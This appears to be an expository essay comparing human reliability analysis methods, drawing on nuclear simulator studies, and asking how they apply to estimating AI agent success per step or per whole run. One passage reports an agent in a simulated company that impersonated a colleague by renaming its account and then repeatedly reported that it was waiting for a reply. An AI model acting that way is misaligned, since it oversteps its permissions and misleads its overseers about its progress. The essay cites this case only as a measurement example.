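The first large test on emergencies was run at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, which has a full simulator of a nuclear control room. The NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) summarizes the results. Fourteen crews of licensed operators each faced a simple and a complicated version of two kinds of accident. Thirteen teams submitted fourteen analyses predicting how the crews would do. Their methods included ASEP (the shortened version of THERP), HEART, ATHEANA and MERMOS. The assessors reviewed these predictions before they saw any crew results.

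In one kind of accident, a tube breaks inside a steam generator, and radioactive water leaks out of the reactor's cooling circuit. The crew has to find and isolate the damaged generator, then cool the reactor and lower its pressure. In the other kind, the steam generators lose their water supply. If the crew cannot restore it, they must switch to "bleed and feed", letting hot water out of the reactor circuit through relief valves while pumping cold water in.

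The table compares observed failures with predictions by two teams. One used ASEP, and the other combined it with THERP for the execution steps. The last column gives the chance of a result at least as far from the prediction as the observed one if the predicted HEP had been correct.

| Event | Crews that failed | Predicted HEP | Chance of such a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to notice a leaking relief valve within five minutes | 7 of 7 | 0.025 (ASEP) | 1 in 160 billion |
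| Failing to isolate the damaged generator in time, without radiation readings | 7 of 14 | 0.02 (ASEP with THERP) | 1 in 260 million |
| Failing to lower the pressure properly, with a faulty coolant pump | 2 of 14 | 0.025 (ASEP) | 5% |
| Failing to lower the pressure properly, without that fault | 1 of 14 | 0.004 (ASEP) | 5% |
| Failing to start bleed and feed before core damage, having missed an earlier deadline | 0 of 7 | 0.312 (ASEP) | 7% |

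Chance cannot explain the results for the leaking valve or the damaged generator. The other three predictions look poor, but a dozen crews are too few to reject them with confidence.

### When analysts left out diagnosis

Both teams assumed that a crew facing a broken tube had nothing left to diagnose once it had entered the emergency procedures, so they counted only the chance of carrying out the steps wrongly. Liao, Bone and colleagues (2012), in *Challenges in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, identify this assumption as a major reason for the low estimates.

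In the case of the leaking valve, a crew could carry out every step correctly and still fail. The crew had just closed the valve after lowering the pressure, and the procedure led them straight on to other checks. The pressure was rising or stable, as it should have been, and clear signs of a leak appeared only after the five minutes were up. In the case of the damaged generator, a steam pipe had also broken and the usual radiation readings were missing. Most crews found no step in the procedure that sent them to the right instructions, and had to work out what was wrong from the rising water level in one generator. All fourteen crews eventually identified the problem, but half took too long.

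These results support the holistic argument that a crew can fail without making any slips. They are weaker evidence against decomposition itself, because the analysts left out diagnosis failures by choice. ASEP includes a curve for estimating those failures from the time available, much like THERP's, and the analysts chose not to use it.

Including diagnosis did not guarantee a good estimate either. The ASEP team included it when analysing the loss of feedwater, and better understood what the crews would face. But the team made a pessimistic assumption about the time available for diagnosis, which is the main reason it estimated a failure probability of 0.312 for an event in which no crew failed.

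### Crews that succeeded by mistake

The complicated loss of feedwater also showed that errors at single steps can be only loosely connected to the outcome. Under the procedure, crews had to start bleed and feed when the water in two of the three steam generators fell below 12%, or when the reactor pressure rose too high. The experimenters had made two of the three level gauges stick above 12%, so the water-level condition never appeared to be met. Seven of the ten crews with usable data failed to start bleed and feed before the generators boiled dry. Most of the crews were busy trying to restore the water supply.

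Three crews met the deadline, two of them more or less by accident. One had started safety injection earlier because it was unsure which procedure to use, and this raised the pressure enough to trigger the other condition. Another failed to lower the pressure in the steam generators as the procedure required, which also raised the reactor pressure. The third crew recognised that the gauges were wrong. It too had trouble lowering the pressure quickly, but the delay gave it more time to work out the true water level.

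An analyst scoring the crews step by step would have recorded an error for the crew that mishandled the pressure, yet that error led to the right action. A conventional THERP tree cannot represent this, because it only allows an error to cause failure, be harmless or be corrected. A count of complete attempts includes such cases as successes but does not show that the crew was lucky. The experts who rated the crews' work gave two of the three successful crews low marks.

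### Richer accounts of what could go wrong

ATHEANA and MERMOS did well at predicting how crews would get into trouble. The NRC rated the MERMOS accounts moderately good to good, and many of their details matched what happened in the simulator runs, particularly for the harder events.

Their HEPs were not consistently better, though. Most of the MERMOS estimates were compatible with the crew results, but they did not rank the events well and differed too little between easy and hard ones. HEART's estimates were among the best in the study for the broken tube but less good for the loss of feedwater. For the broken tube, its team had difficulty finding a suitable task type and used the same one repeatedly.

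One team used Enhanced Bayesian THERP, which combines expert ratings of five factors with a curve based on the time available. For the broken tube, the team's HEPs were mostly within the range that the crew data allowed and in the right order of difficulty. But the team had trouble identifying which factors made the events difficult. The NRC notes that errors in the individual ratings can cancel out, since the method depends on their combined effect and on the time available. A plant that used those ratings to choose improvements could choose the wrong ones.

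ATHEANA's estimates mostly matched the results poorly for the broken tube, but very closely for the loss of feedwater. Forester, Dang and colleagues explain in *Conclusions on Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Methods* that by then the team had seen how the Halden crews did in the first round and had adjusted its estimates accordingly. The team also included a former trainer who could say that crews had made a certain mistake perhaps twice in a thousand training runs, which is close to an informal count of complete attempts. The close match may therefore come more from the trainer's memory and the feedback than from ATHEANA's search for misleading contexts. The study did not fully test that search, because the organisers had already decided what would go wrong in the plant.

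Across all the methods, estimates for the same event typically differed by a factor of about 100 for the broken tube and 10 for the loss of feedwater, even without the highest and lowest. The teams as a group recognised which events were hardest, and most put the HEP for the missed bleed-and-feed deadline above 0.1, but many estimates for the hardest events were too low.

No method was consistently the most accurate, and none gave consistently cautious estimates. This matters because analysts often screen with simple methods such as ASEP and SPAR-H, assuming the estimates err on the high side. An analyst who had screened out the leaking valve on an estimate of 0.025 would have dismissed an event in which every crew failed.

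The NRC also noticed that methods based on performance shaping factors tended to handle the execution of a task better, while those based on stories of failure had an advantage for assessment and decisions. It recommended combining the two kinds of method and began work with EPRI on a hybrid called IDHEAS (Integrated Decision-tree Human Event Analysis System).

### A second chance to act

The seven crews that missed the bleed-and-feed deadline provided a rare test of dependence between failure events. All seven still started bleed and feed in time to prevent core damage, one with only about a minute to spare.

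Most teams had used dependence rules based on THERP, and their estimates were too high. Under THERP's equation for high dependence, each crew would have had at least a 50% chance of failing again, so the probability of seven successes in a row would have been less than 1%. Under moderate dependence, each crew's chance of failing again would have been at least one in seven, and the probability of seven successes could have been up to 34%. The result is strong evidence against high dependence in this case, but not against weaker dependence.

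The crews' situation had improved. They had about 25 more minutes, the work of restoring the water supply no longer distracted them, and the faulty gauges showed flat lines once the generators were dry, which made the fault easier to spot. Analysts using THERP's rules usually ask whether the crew, procedure and place are the same, and here all three were. The finding supports Whaley and Kelly's recommendation to ask what the crew will learn after its first failure. However, it comes from one type of accident, and new information will not always be as helpful.

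### Separating the analysts from the methods

At Halden, only SPAR-H was used by two teams, so if a method did badly, the fault could have been in the method or in the way one team used it. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) describes a later study at an American plant that addressed this problem. It had at least two teams use each of four methods. The nine teams visited the plant, interviewed its trainers and watched a crew in the simulator before making their predictions.

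Four crews then took part. Liao, Forester and colleagues (2014), in *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study*, report these results for the four events with data:

| Scenario | Crews that failed | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the water that cools and seals the reactor coolant pumps | 4 of 4 | Very difficult |
| Loss of feedwater followed by a broken steam generator tube, later event | 3 of 4 | Difficult |
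| The same scenario, earlier event | 0 of 4 | Fairly difficult to difficult |
| Broken tube without complications | 0 of 3 | Easy |

Teams using the same method mostly gave estimates within about a factor of ten of each other, and most ranked the events roughly correctly. Many again underestimated the hardest event. All the teams agreed on which event was easiest, but their HEPs for it varied widely. Liao and colleagues think this shows a lack of consensus about how often people fail when conditions are good.

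The two ATHEANA teams, who relied on expert judgement, agreed more than the two SPAR-H teams, who chose multipliers from a worksheet. ASEP's teams were also relatively consistent. This counts somewhat against the view that a fixed calculation makes results more repeatable. With so few teams per method, one unusual analysis could have reversed the order, but the result gives no reason to single out expert judgement as unreliable.

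Forester and colleagues sorted the causes of disagreement into those due mainly to the method, those due mainly to the analyst, and those due to both:

| Mainly the method | Mainly the analyst | Both |
|---|---|---|
| How to divide the task | Whether to give credit for recovery | Which performance shaping factor covers a given problem |
| How to estimate the time an action takes | What to conclude from interviews with trainers | How strongly to rate that factor |
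| How to treat complicated situations | Whether to check that the final HEPs look reasonable | How to turn a detailed account into a number |

They attribute differences in how analysts divide the task to the methods, because most methods offer little guidance on it. Two competent analysts can follow the same instructions and end up with different steps. This can change which actions they group together, how they treat dependence, and whether they notice the decisions operators make while following a procedure. Credit for recovery depends more on the analyst's preference. Some analysts gave none because they wanted a cautious result.

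Similar HEPs could also conceal disagreement. Teams using the same method sometimes arrived at nearly the same number for different reasons, with one attributing most of the risk to diagnosis and another to execution. Either analysis would serve equally well in a risk model, but a plant manager might improve the alarms after reading the first and move the switches after reading the second.

The estimates varied less than they had at Halden. Liao, Forester and colleagues suggest that the plant visits may have helped, or that the teams found American crews easier to predict. Many of the analysts also knew the Halden results and may have learned from them, for instance, not to leave out diagnosis. It is therefore hard to credit the methods themselves for the improvement.

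### Too few crews and too few failures

The simulator studies are most informative about events that people often get wrong. When seven of ten crews fail, the true HEP very likely lies within a range whose upper end is about twice its lower end. When none of fourteen crews fails, the NRC calculates a range from 0.0001 to 0.13, which includes almost any estimate an analyst might give for an easy event.

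Running a few more crews would not help much. If an event's true HEP is 0.01, there is an 87% chance that fourteen crews will all succeed. If it is 0.001, the chance is 99%. Seeing no failures therefore hardly distinguishes the two HEPs, although one is ten times the other. It would take about 300 crews to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure at an HEP of 0.01, and many events in a risk assessment are rarer than that.

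The organisers at Halden dealt with this partly by making the events harder. They disabled instruments, set short deadlines and ran the crews with one operator fewer than usual. The teams making predictions knew about these conditions, so the comparison was fair. But the observed failure rates do not apply directly to a working plant. They are also weak evidence about the ordinary tasks for which THERP's tables were mainly intended, and Kirwan's test is still better evidence for those. Because the numbers were small, the assessors gave more weight to whether teams had foreseen the crews' difficulties than to whether their HEPs were right. That may have favoured methods such as MERMOS, which produce a detailed story.

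Having one team per method is an even greater problem for comparing the two styles. EDF built MERMOS and supplied the team that used it, while other teams applied methods that others had developed. ATHEANA benefited from its trainer. Even the American study had only two or three teams per method, and none used HEART, SLIM or MERMOS.

None of these studies varied only the way analysts divided a task. Kirwan came closest, with ten assessors for each method, but THERP and HEART also differ in their tables and in how they adjust for conditions. A direct test would give comparable analysts the same events and background data, and randomly assign them to estimate either the steps or the whole action. The events would have to include both routine work and emergencies, and operators would have to fail often enough in the simulator for researchers to count the failures.

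## The case for per-step estimates of AI agents

At Halden, fourteen crews were too few to measure an error that happens once in a hundred attempts. An evaluator can run an AI agent far more than fourteen times, but some runs take days, and some tasks are too long to test. Advocates of per-step estimates instead measure how often single steps go wrong and calculate the whole task's failure rate from that.

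The calculation for the ten valves, with the same assumptions, gives the chance that an agent completes N steps if it gets each one right with probability p:

P(success) = pᴺ

If the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of completing the whole task falls below half at 69 steps. At 99.9% per step, it falls below half at 693 steps, so cutting the error rate tenfold lets the agent take on tasks ten times as long.

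Per-step estimates can also reduce the amount of testing needed if an evaluator can test steps separately, for example by picking 10,000 at random from a task that has a million. Counting the steps in complete runs doesn't bring the same saving. A hundred runs of 50 steps each contain up to 5,000 steps, but if one error ends a run and ten runs fail, the evaluator has seen only ten errors. The estimate is then about equally precise whether the evaluator divides by runs or by steps.

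The evaluator can then project the result to a task nobody has run. If an agent makes ten errors in 10,000 separately tested steps, its error rate is 0.1%, and it should complete a 1,000-step task 37% of the time. But with only ten errors, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%, which gives a success rate between 16% and 62%.

Developers can also use step-level failure rates, but not an overall rate, to find where a check would help most, as in the three-step THERP tree.

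### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies the argument to large language models (LLMs), using the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as needed and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with D disks takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take at least 1,048,575. Cognizant, whose laboratory led the work, reports in *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) that researchers at Apple had found that reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1 failed completely beyond about eight disks, or 255 moves.

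In the new system, called MAKER, the model makes one move per call. The prompt gives the rules, the current position, the previous move and a fixed procedure. If the previous move did not move the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. The model returns its move and the new position, which the system passes to the next call. The prompt leaves out all earlier moves, so a long record of them cannot cause errors.

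The system asks for several answers at each step and stops when one answer is k votes ahead of every other. Meyerson and colleagues assume the worst case, in which all the wrong answers agree with each other. If a single answer is right with probability p, the right answer then wins the vote with probability

P(step right) = pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

and the chance of getting all s steps right is

P(task right) = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

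When k = 1, there is no voting, and the formula reduces to p^s. The table shows its results for the 20-disk puzzle.

| Error rate of a single answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 0 | 35% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | About 0 | About 0 | 34% | 98.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 | 97.6% |

A slightly larger margin therefore offsets a very large number of steps. At an error rate of 0.1% and k = 3, making the puzzle ten times as long would lower the success rate only from 99.9% to 99.0%.

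Voting works well only if the steps are small, because two long answers seldom match exactly. Under the cost formula of Meyerson and colleagues, at 99% accuracy per move, solving the puzzle would be about 17,000 times as expensive if each call produced 1,000 moves instead of one.

MAKER also discards suspect answers before they count as votes, namely those that are not in the requested format or are longer than 750 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. In one very long answer, the model misread the position, found three legal moves where the procedure allows one, and repeated the same reasoning until it reached the length limit.

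Before the full run, the researchers measured the error rates of several models on random steps and used them to choose the design. Among the commercial models, OpenAI's o3-mini made the fewest errors and GPT-4.1 nano had the lowest price per token. But the researchers calculated from the formula that GPT-4.1 mini, with a margin of three votes, would be the cheapest way to reach a 95% chance of finishing the puzzle. Three votes is the smallest margin that gives that chance for any error rate from about 0.02% to 0.37%.

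MAKER then made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. A single successful run is weak evidence of a high success rate, since a system that succeeds one time in twenty could have produced it by luck. Counting individual moves instead does not strengthen the evidence, because a per-move error rate of just under three in a million would give the same one-in-twenty chance of a perfect run. The votes are more informative, because the number of undecided steps fell exponentially after the first three rounds, as the formula predicts.

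### Votes that share a mistake

The formula also assumes that a second answer to the same step is independent of the first. Meyerson and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-4.1 mini the same 10,000 steps twice, and it got no step wrong both times. If the model made about ten errors each time, this is strong evidence against anything like THERP's high dependence, under which about half of the errors would have recurred. It is weaker evidence against moderate dependence, under which the chance of seeing no repeats would still be about one in five.

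Some errors recurred in the full puzzle. At an error rate of 0.1%, the first two votes should both be wrong at only about one of the million steps. This happened much more often when the researchers included long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, and less often when they discarded both. Step 10,241 needed 18 votes. In two of the wrong answers, the model read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end and treated disk 14 as the top disk instead of disk 2.

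A single unreliable step can matter more than the average error rate. Suppose the model got one step wrong 60% of the time, always with the same wrong answer. The average over a million steps would hardly change, but the right answer would win the vote at that step only 23% of the time, so the chance of finishing the puzzle would fall from 99.9% to 23%. An evaluator who tested 10,000 random steps would probably miss the problem.

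### What made the calculation possible

The puzzle has three features that suit a per-step estimate:

- The procedure allows only one correct move from each position, so a program can mark every answer.
- Each call receives the complete state of the puzzle, so the model does not have to remember or find out anything.
- The error rate hardly changed as the number of disks rose, so a sample of steps could stand for the whole task.

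The researchers also counted any error as a failure, so they did not need to estimate recovery after a wrong move. Because the prompt included the procedure, the model did not have to plan. Cognizant describes the result as executing a known plan and names planning as a next step.

Meyerson and colleagues began to address this with a version in which models also divide the task themselves. Given enough votes, it solved every multiplication of two five-digit numbers in their test and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. However, multiplication problems are fully specified and have known answers. The paper leaves open how many important tasks can be divided this way.

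### What counts as a step

In less orderly work, an evaluator first has to decide what to count. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, argue that no single step count defines a long task. In one case they describe, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

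That run contained 98 actions, but only two, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent. If those two are counted as the errors, the error rate is 2% per action, or 100% per outside change. If each turn of pointless waiting also counts as an error, the rate per action is over 80%. None of these figures is wrong, but at most one can be the right p for a given N.

N is also hard to know in advance. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. At 99% per step, the formula gives a success rate of 82% for twenty steps and 45% for eighty. If an evaluator takes N from runs that went badly, the same errors lower the estimate twice, once through p and once through N.

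### Steps that are neither right nor wrong

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a step as one message from the agent. Human experts labelled 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs from five models and four sets of tasks, ranging from web research to customer service. They labelled a step +1 if it was correct and advanced the task, −1 if it was incorrect or harmful, and 0 if it was reasonable but achieved little. For example, a step that opens a valid web address but gets an error page would be labelled 0, because the agent has done nothing wrong but is no closer to an answer.

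Between 3% and 10% of steps were neutral, depending on the kind of task and whether the run succeeded. An evaluator could leave neutral steps out of both p and N, but to make a projection would then have to predict how many of a new task's steps won't be neutral.

Fan and colleagues also use an error-propagation rule. Once an agent makes a mistake, every later step that depends on it gets a −1 until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. This suits their purpose of judging the quality of a run, but it makes the labels unsuitable for multiplying into an estimate for the whole run. In the customer-service runs, the experts marked about 30% of steps as wrong, and the average run had 14 steps. The formula would predict success in fewer than 1% of these runs, but half of them succeeded.

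The discrepancy arises partly because the rule counts one mistake many times, and partly because a run can succeed despite mistakes. The successful customer-service runs averaged about one wrong step each, whereas in the Hanoi calculation a single wrong move would have meant failure.

Counting only the first error in each run would avoid the repetition, but the chance of a first error was not stable either. In the web-research tasks, many first errors came at the first step, often because the agent called a tool in an invalid format. In customer service, first errors tended to come later, when the agent broke a company policy or misunderstood a new request. An error rate measured at the start of such a conversation would be a poor predictor of the rate later on.

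Per-step rates can rank models in the wrong order. Qwen3-4B, the smallest of the five models, had the lowest share of successful runs but a relatively high share of correct steps. It tended to stop early on difficult tasks, before making more errors. A developer who chose a model by its per-step error rate might therefore favour one that leaves difficult tasks unfinished.

### The cost of labelling

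How easy step-level data are to collect also depends on who labels the steps. A program can check a move in the Hanoi puzzle, but Fan and colleagues needed two trained people to label each run. Before discussing their differences, the two labellers agreed on 89.1% of steps. That is good agreement for judgements of this kind, but too low to measure an error rate of 1%, because they disagreed on about 11% of steps.

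Language models could do the labelling more cheaply. The best of the 20 models that Fan and colleagues tested, a version of Google's Gemini 3 Flash, matched 81.6% of the experts' labels, but it agreed with them on where the run first went wrong in only 65.8% of runs. Models' accuracy at locating the first error fell by 11 to 22 percentage points in the longest quarter of runs. Evaluators would most like to use automatic labelling on these long runs, because they cost the most to repeat.

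The two models whose mistakes Fan and colleagues examined in detail also erred mainly by marking incorrect steps as correct. An evaluator who relied on such labels would probably underestimate the error rate per step and, after multiplying over many steps, overestimate the success rate for the whole task by much more.

Careful readers can also disagree about where a failure began. Wang and colleagues had a language model trace the origin of the error in 88 failed runs from a public collection. People had already marked the decisive mistake in these runs, which is the step whose correction would have led to success. The model's task was to find the first harmful departure, and in 37 of the runs it placed the origin earlier than people had. For a per-step estimate, the choice between these labels changes how many steps the agent is counted as completing before its first error.

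### An assumed error rate

Step accuracy is hard to measure, so people may be tempted to assume a figure. *Less Is More* (Narasimhan, 2026) compared ways of using a language model to answer questions about program code through Joern, a tool that analyses code without running it. In one approach, the model filled in a short structured form, and ordinary software turned the form into a query. In another, it worked as an agent, choosing one analysis tool after another. With the model Qwen 2.5 72B, the form gave the right result in 58% of trials and the agent in 25%. With two smaller models, the agent succeeded in 15%.

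Narasimhan suggests that errors accumulated over the agent's steps. At 90% accuracy per step, a run with four tool calls would succeed about 66% of the time, and a run of the average length, 4.8 steps, about 60% of the time. But the experiment did not measure accuracy per step, and Narasimhan acknowledges that it did not isolate accumulation as the cause.

The assumed step accuracy also fits the data poorly, because it predicts a success rate of 59%, more than twice the 25% that Narasimhan observed. A step accuracy of about 75% would match the observed rate, but that number is derived from the rate and so cannot explain it. Narasimhan also describes other problems, such as agents that kept exploring without reaching a conclusion. Eight of the 60 trials with the larger model reached the ten-step limit without an answer.

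The results for individual tasks are also evidence against a constant error rate. The agent using the larger model tried each of 20 tasks three times. It solved four of them every time, two some of the time and 14 never. If every attempt had had a 25% chance of success, the agent would probably have solved no task all three times and failed about eight completely. The three attempts at each task were probably similar, because Narasimhan had set the model to vary its answers as little as possible. Even so, 90% per step poorly describes both the tasks the agent always solved and those it never solved. The fit between success rates and task length is separate evidence, which comes from counting whole runs.

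### Human reliability methods applied to agents

No published study appears to have used THERP, HEART or a similar method to calculate an error probability for an AI agent. The closest attempt is *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025), which takes the "dirty dozen", a list of twelve causes of human error, and proposes an agent equivalent for each. Fatigue becomes a task that needs more context than the agent can process, stress becomes an environment that changes faster than the model can respond, and a lack of resources becomes a missing software connection. These equivalents resemble performance shaping factors, but the paper gives no multipliers or probabilities.

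Other authors borrow from neighbouring fields. In *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems*, Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024) include human reliability analysis in a framework for AI systems, but treat the people who build and use a system as the source of human error. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ask whether agents behave consistently across runs, withstand small changes, fail predictably and keep their errors within bounds. These questions concern behaviour over complete runs and can be answered without a THERP-style tree.

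Some work instead uses AI to study people. *TEAM-SimHRA* (2026) uses several language-model agents to simulate a human team, because established HRA methods cannot directly represent how team members interact. In *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis*, Hildebrandt proposes using language models to support human analysts within a structured process, and warns of probabilities that seem plausible but have not been reviewed.

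The rules that human reliability analysis uses to combine probabilities apply to any sequence of steps, whether a person or an AI agent carries them out. But THERP's values for skipped instructions and HEART's multiplier for boredom describe people, and there is no reason to expect them to hold for a language model. An evaluator who wanted similar tables for agents would have to measure how often a given model chooses the wrong tool or copies a value incorrectly, and how much a longer context raises those rates. The evaluator would also have to repeat the measurements for each new model, whereas THERP's developers could assume that operators at different plants were much alike.

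## The case for whole-run estimates of AI agents

An evaluator who runs an agent on whole tasks and counts the failed runs does not have to define or label steps, or decide how errors combine. A wrong assumption that spoils ten actions counts as one failure, and a mistake that the agent corrects in time counts as none. The count also includes failures that are not errors in any single step. In Narasimhan's experiment, some runs reached the step limit without an answer, though every tool call may have been reasonable. An agent can also misread its assignment and carry out every step of the wrong task correctly.

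Advocates of ATHEANA and MERMOS assess the whole action on similar grounds, but they had too few complete attempts to estimate failure by counting, so they relied on judgement. A crew also remembers an accident it has practised, so researchers can't repeat it with the same crew and expect a fresh result. An evaluator can, however, restore an AI agent's files to their starting state and run the agent again as if for the first time.

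Agents also lack the fixed procedure that a THERP analyst uses to draw the tree. When Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, agents chose similar types of action across runs, but the order of those actions varied much more, so a list of steps based on one run may not describe the next.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose an agent completes n independent runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is q, the chance of that result is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5%:

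q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An evaluator therefore needs about 3,000 runs without a failure to show that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 runs. If one run fails, the evaluator needs about 4,700 runs in all, and if two fail, about 6,300. If each run takes a day, 3,000 runs would take one copy of the agent eight years, though many copies can work at once.

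An agent that only just meets the standard will usually fail this test. One that fails once in 2,000 runs, half the permitted rate, has a 22% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. An agent would have to fail only about once in 28,000 runs to have a 90% chance of passing.

Testing steps separately does not reduce the amount of testing needed. For a 100-step task to fail less than once in 1,000 runs, the product pᴺ implies a step error rate below about 1 in 100,000. Showing that takes about 300,000 steps without an error, as many as in 3,000 complete runs, and the result still depends on the assumption that errors are independent.

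Common failures take far fewer runs to measure than rare ones. If ten of 100 runs fail, the 95% confidence interval is about 5% to 18%, which is enough to reject an agent for work that must succeed 99% of the time.

The scoring must be more accurate than the agent. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer service simulation, because other researchers had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answer keys. Measured success was markedly higher on the smaller set. A scoring program that wrongly failed one good run in 500 would make it practically impossible to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000.

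### Many runs of a few tasks

The 3/n bound applies only to tasks like those tested. Suppose the 3,000 clean runs were 100 runs on each of 30 tasks. The agent is very reliable on those 30, but it could still fail every time on nearly 10% of other tasks of the same kind, because the evaluator sampled only 30 tasks. Running 3,000 different tasks once each would give the 0.1% bound for a new task from the same source.

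Long tasks are especially scarce. METR, a research organisation, maintains a well-known collection of mostly software tasks. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the original data had only 14 tasks that take a person between one and four hours. The current version has 228 tasks of all lengths, but METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

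A whole-run estimate also applies only to one combination of model and supporting software, so a developer who changes the software needs a new set of runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs in which agents tried to repair faults in real software projects. The model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks when one program connected it to its tools and 34.9% when another did.

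### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

The average success rate does not show whether an agent that has succeeded at a task would succeed again. Evaluators measure this consistency with pass^k, the probability that k runs of the same task all succeed, whereas pass@k is the probability that at least one of them does. If every task were equally hard and the runs were independent, pass^k would be the single-run success rate raised to the power k.

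The table compares that figure with results from three sources. Bjarnason and colleagues ran 500 repair tasks ten times each and calculated the results for five runs. In *EarthRecord* (2026), agents used satellite images to answer 226 questions about changes in land, three times each. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) includes five runs of 87 tasks by an agent using Anthropic's Sonnet model.

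| Agent | Runs per task | Average success on one run | At least one success | All runs succeed | All succeed, if tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2, software repair | 5 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% | 10% |
| DeepSWE-preview, software repair | 5 | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, satellite images | 3 | 88.8% | 91.2% | 85.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6 Luna, satellite images | 3 | 40.4% | 62.8% | 18.6% | 7% |
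| Sonnet agent | 5 | 19.3% | 27.6% | 13.8% | 0.03% |

Every agent succeeded consistently on a smaller share of tasks than its average success rate, so a company that needs the same job done correctly every day can't rely on the average. But the agents were far more consistent than they would have been if each run had independently had the average chance of success. Most of the variation was between tasks, not between runs of the same task. Devstral-2, for example, solved about half of the tasks on all five runs and about a quarter on none.

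*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports the same pattern in METR's data. In 83% of cases, an agent's repeated runs of a task either all succeeded or all failed. If each run's outcome had depended only on the agent and the task's length, the figure would have been about 60%.

An average over many tasks is therefore a poor guide to any one of them. A user with a particular job would learn more from running it 20 times than from a published success rate. Retrying also helps less than it would if attempts were independent. With five independent attempts per task, each with a 63.5% chance of success, Devstral-2 would solve over 99% of the tasks at least once, but it solved 76%.

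Agents are least consistent on tasks near the limit of what they can do. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), an agent using DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted each planning and optimisation problem three times. Of the 34 hard problems, it solved 11 at least once but only one all three times. Its success rate on these problems is therefore 32% if an evaluator counts the best of three runs, and 3% if all three must succeed.

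Rabanser and colleagues measured the consistency of 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Accuracy rose considerably over that period, but consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of its runs that succeed. With five runs per task, the score is 1 if all the runs agree and 0.04 if they split three to two. The score is useful only alongside the success rate, because an agent that always fails scores as well as one that always succeeds. This may partly explain the smaller models' results.

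An agent's runs can differ even when the model's deliberate randomness is turned off. Bjarnason and colleagues set the "temperature", which controls that randomness, to zero and still saw success rates vary between passes through the tasks. Small numerical differences in the computation can change a word. Two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and the agent then followed a different strategy in each.

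Runs may also be less independent than the 3/n bound assumes. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, the Sonnet agent's scores varied between runs on 25% of the 87 tasks. When the evaluators repeated 50 of those tasks in a separate campaign with the same configuration, the scores varied on 46% of them. Either the 50 tasks were unusually variable or something had changed between the campaigns. If conditions differ from week to week, 3,000 runs in one night could all benefit from the same good conditions.

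### Elementary questions

AI models are also inconsistent on questions that people find easy. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote 544 elementary questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a group, the five averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

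The best five models answered correctly at least once in every group, so the models could evidently do what the questions required. Of the remaining errors, 73% involved visual perception. The results probably overstate how often models fail on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues built each group from a question that at least one model had got wrong.

Kelly and colleagues limited the exam to single questions, without tools or multi-step work, so that the results would reflect the model alone. An agent on a long run may make the same elementary errors more often because it has more opportunities, or it may notice and correct them. The 86% is therefore neither a per-step rate to multiply across a run nor a whole-run rate for any agent.

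### A half-life measured in human time

Some researchers have used whole-run results to infer what happens during a run. Their data come mainly from METR, which times skilled people on each task and then runs agents on it. METR summarises an agent by its 50% time horizon, the time people take on tasks at which the agent succeeds half the time. METR (2026) explains that this measures how much human labour the agent can replace, and that the agent itself may take much more or less time.

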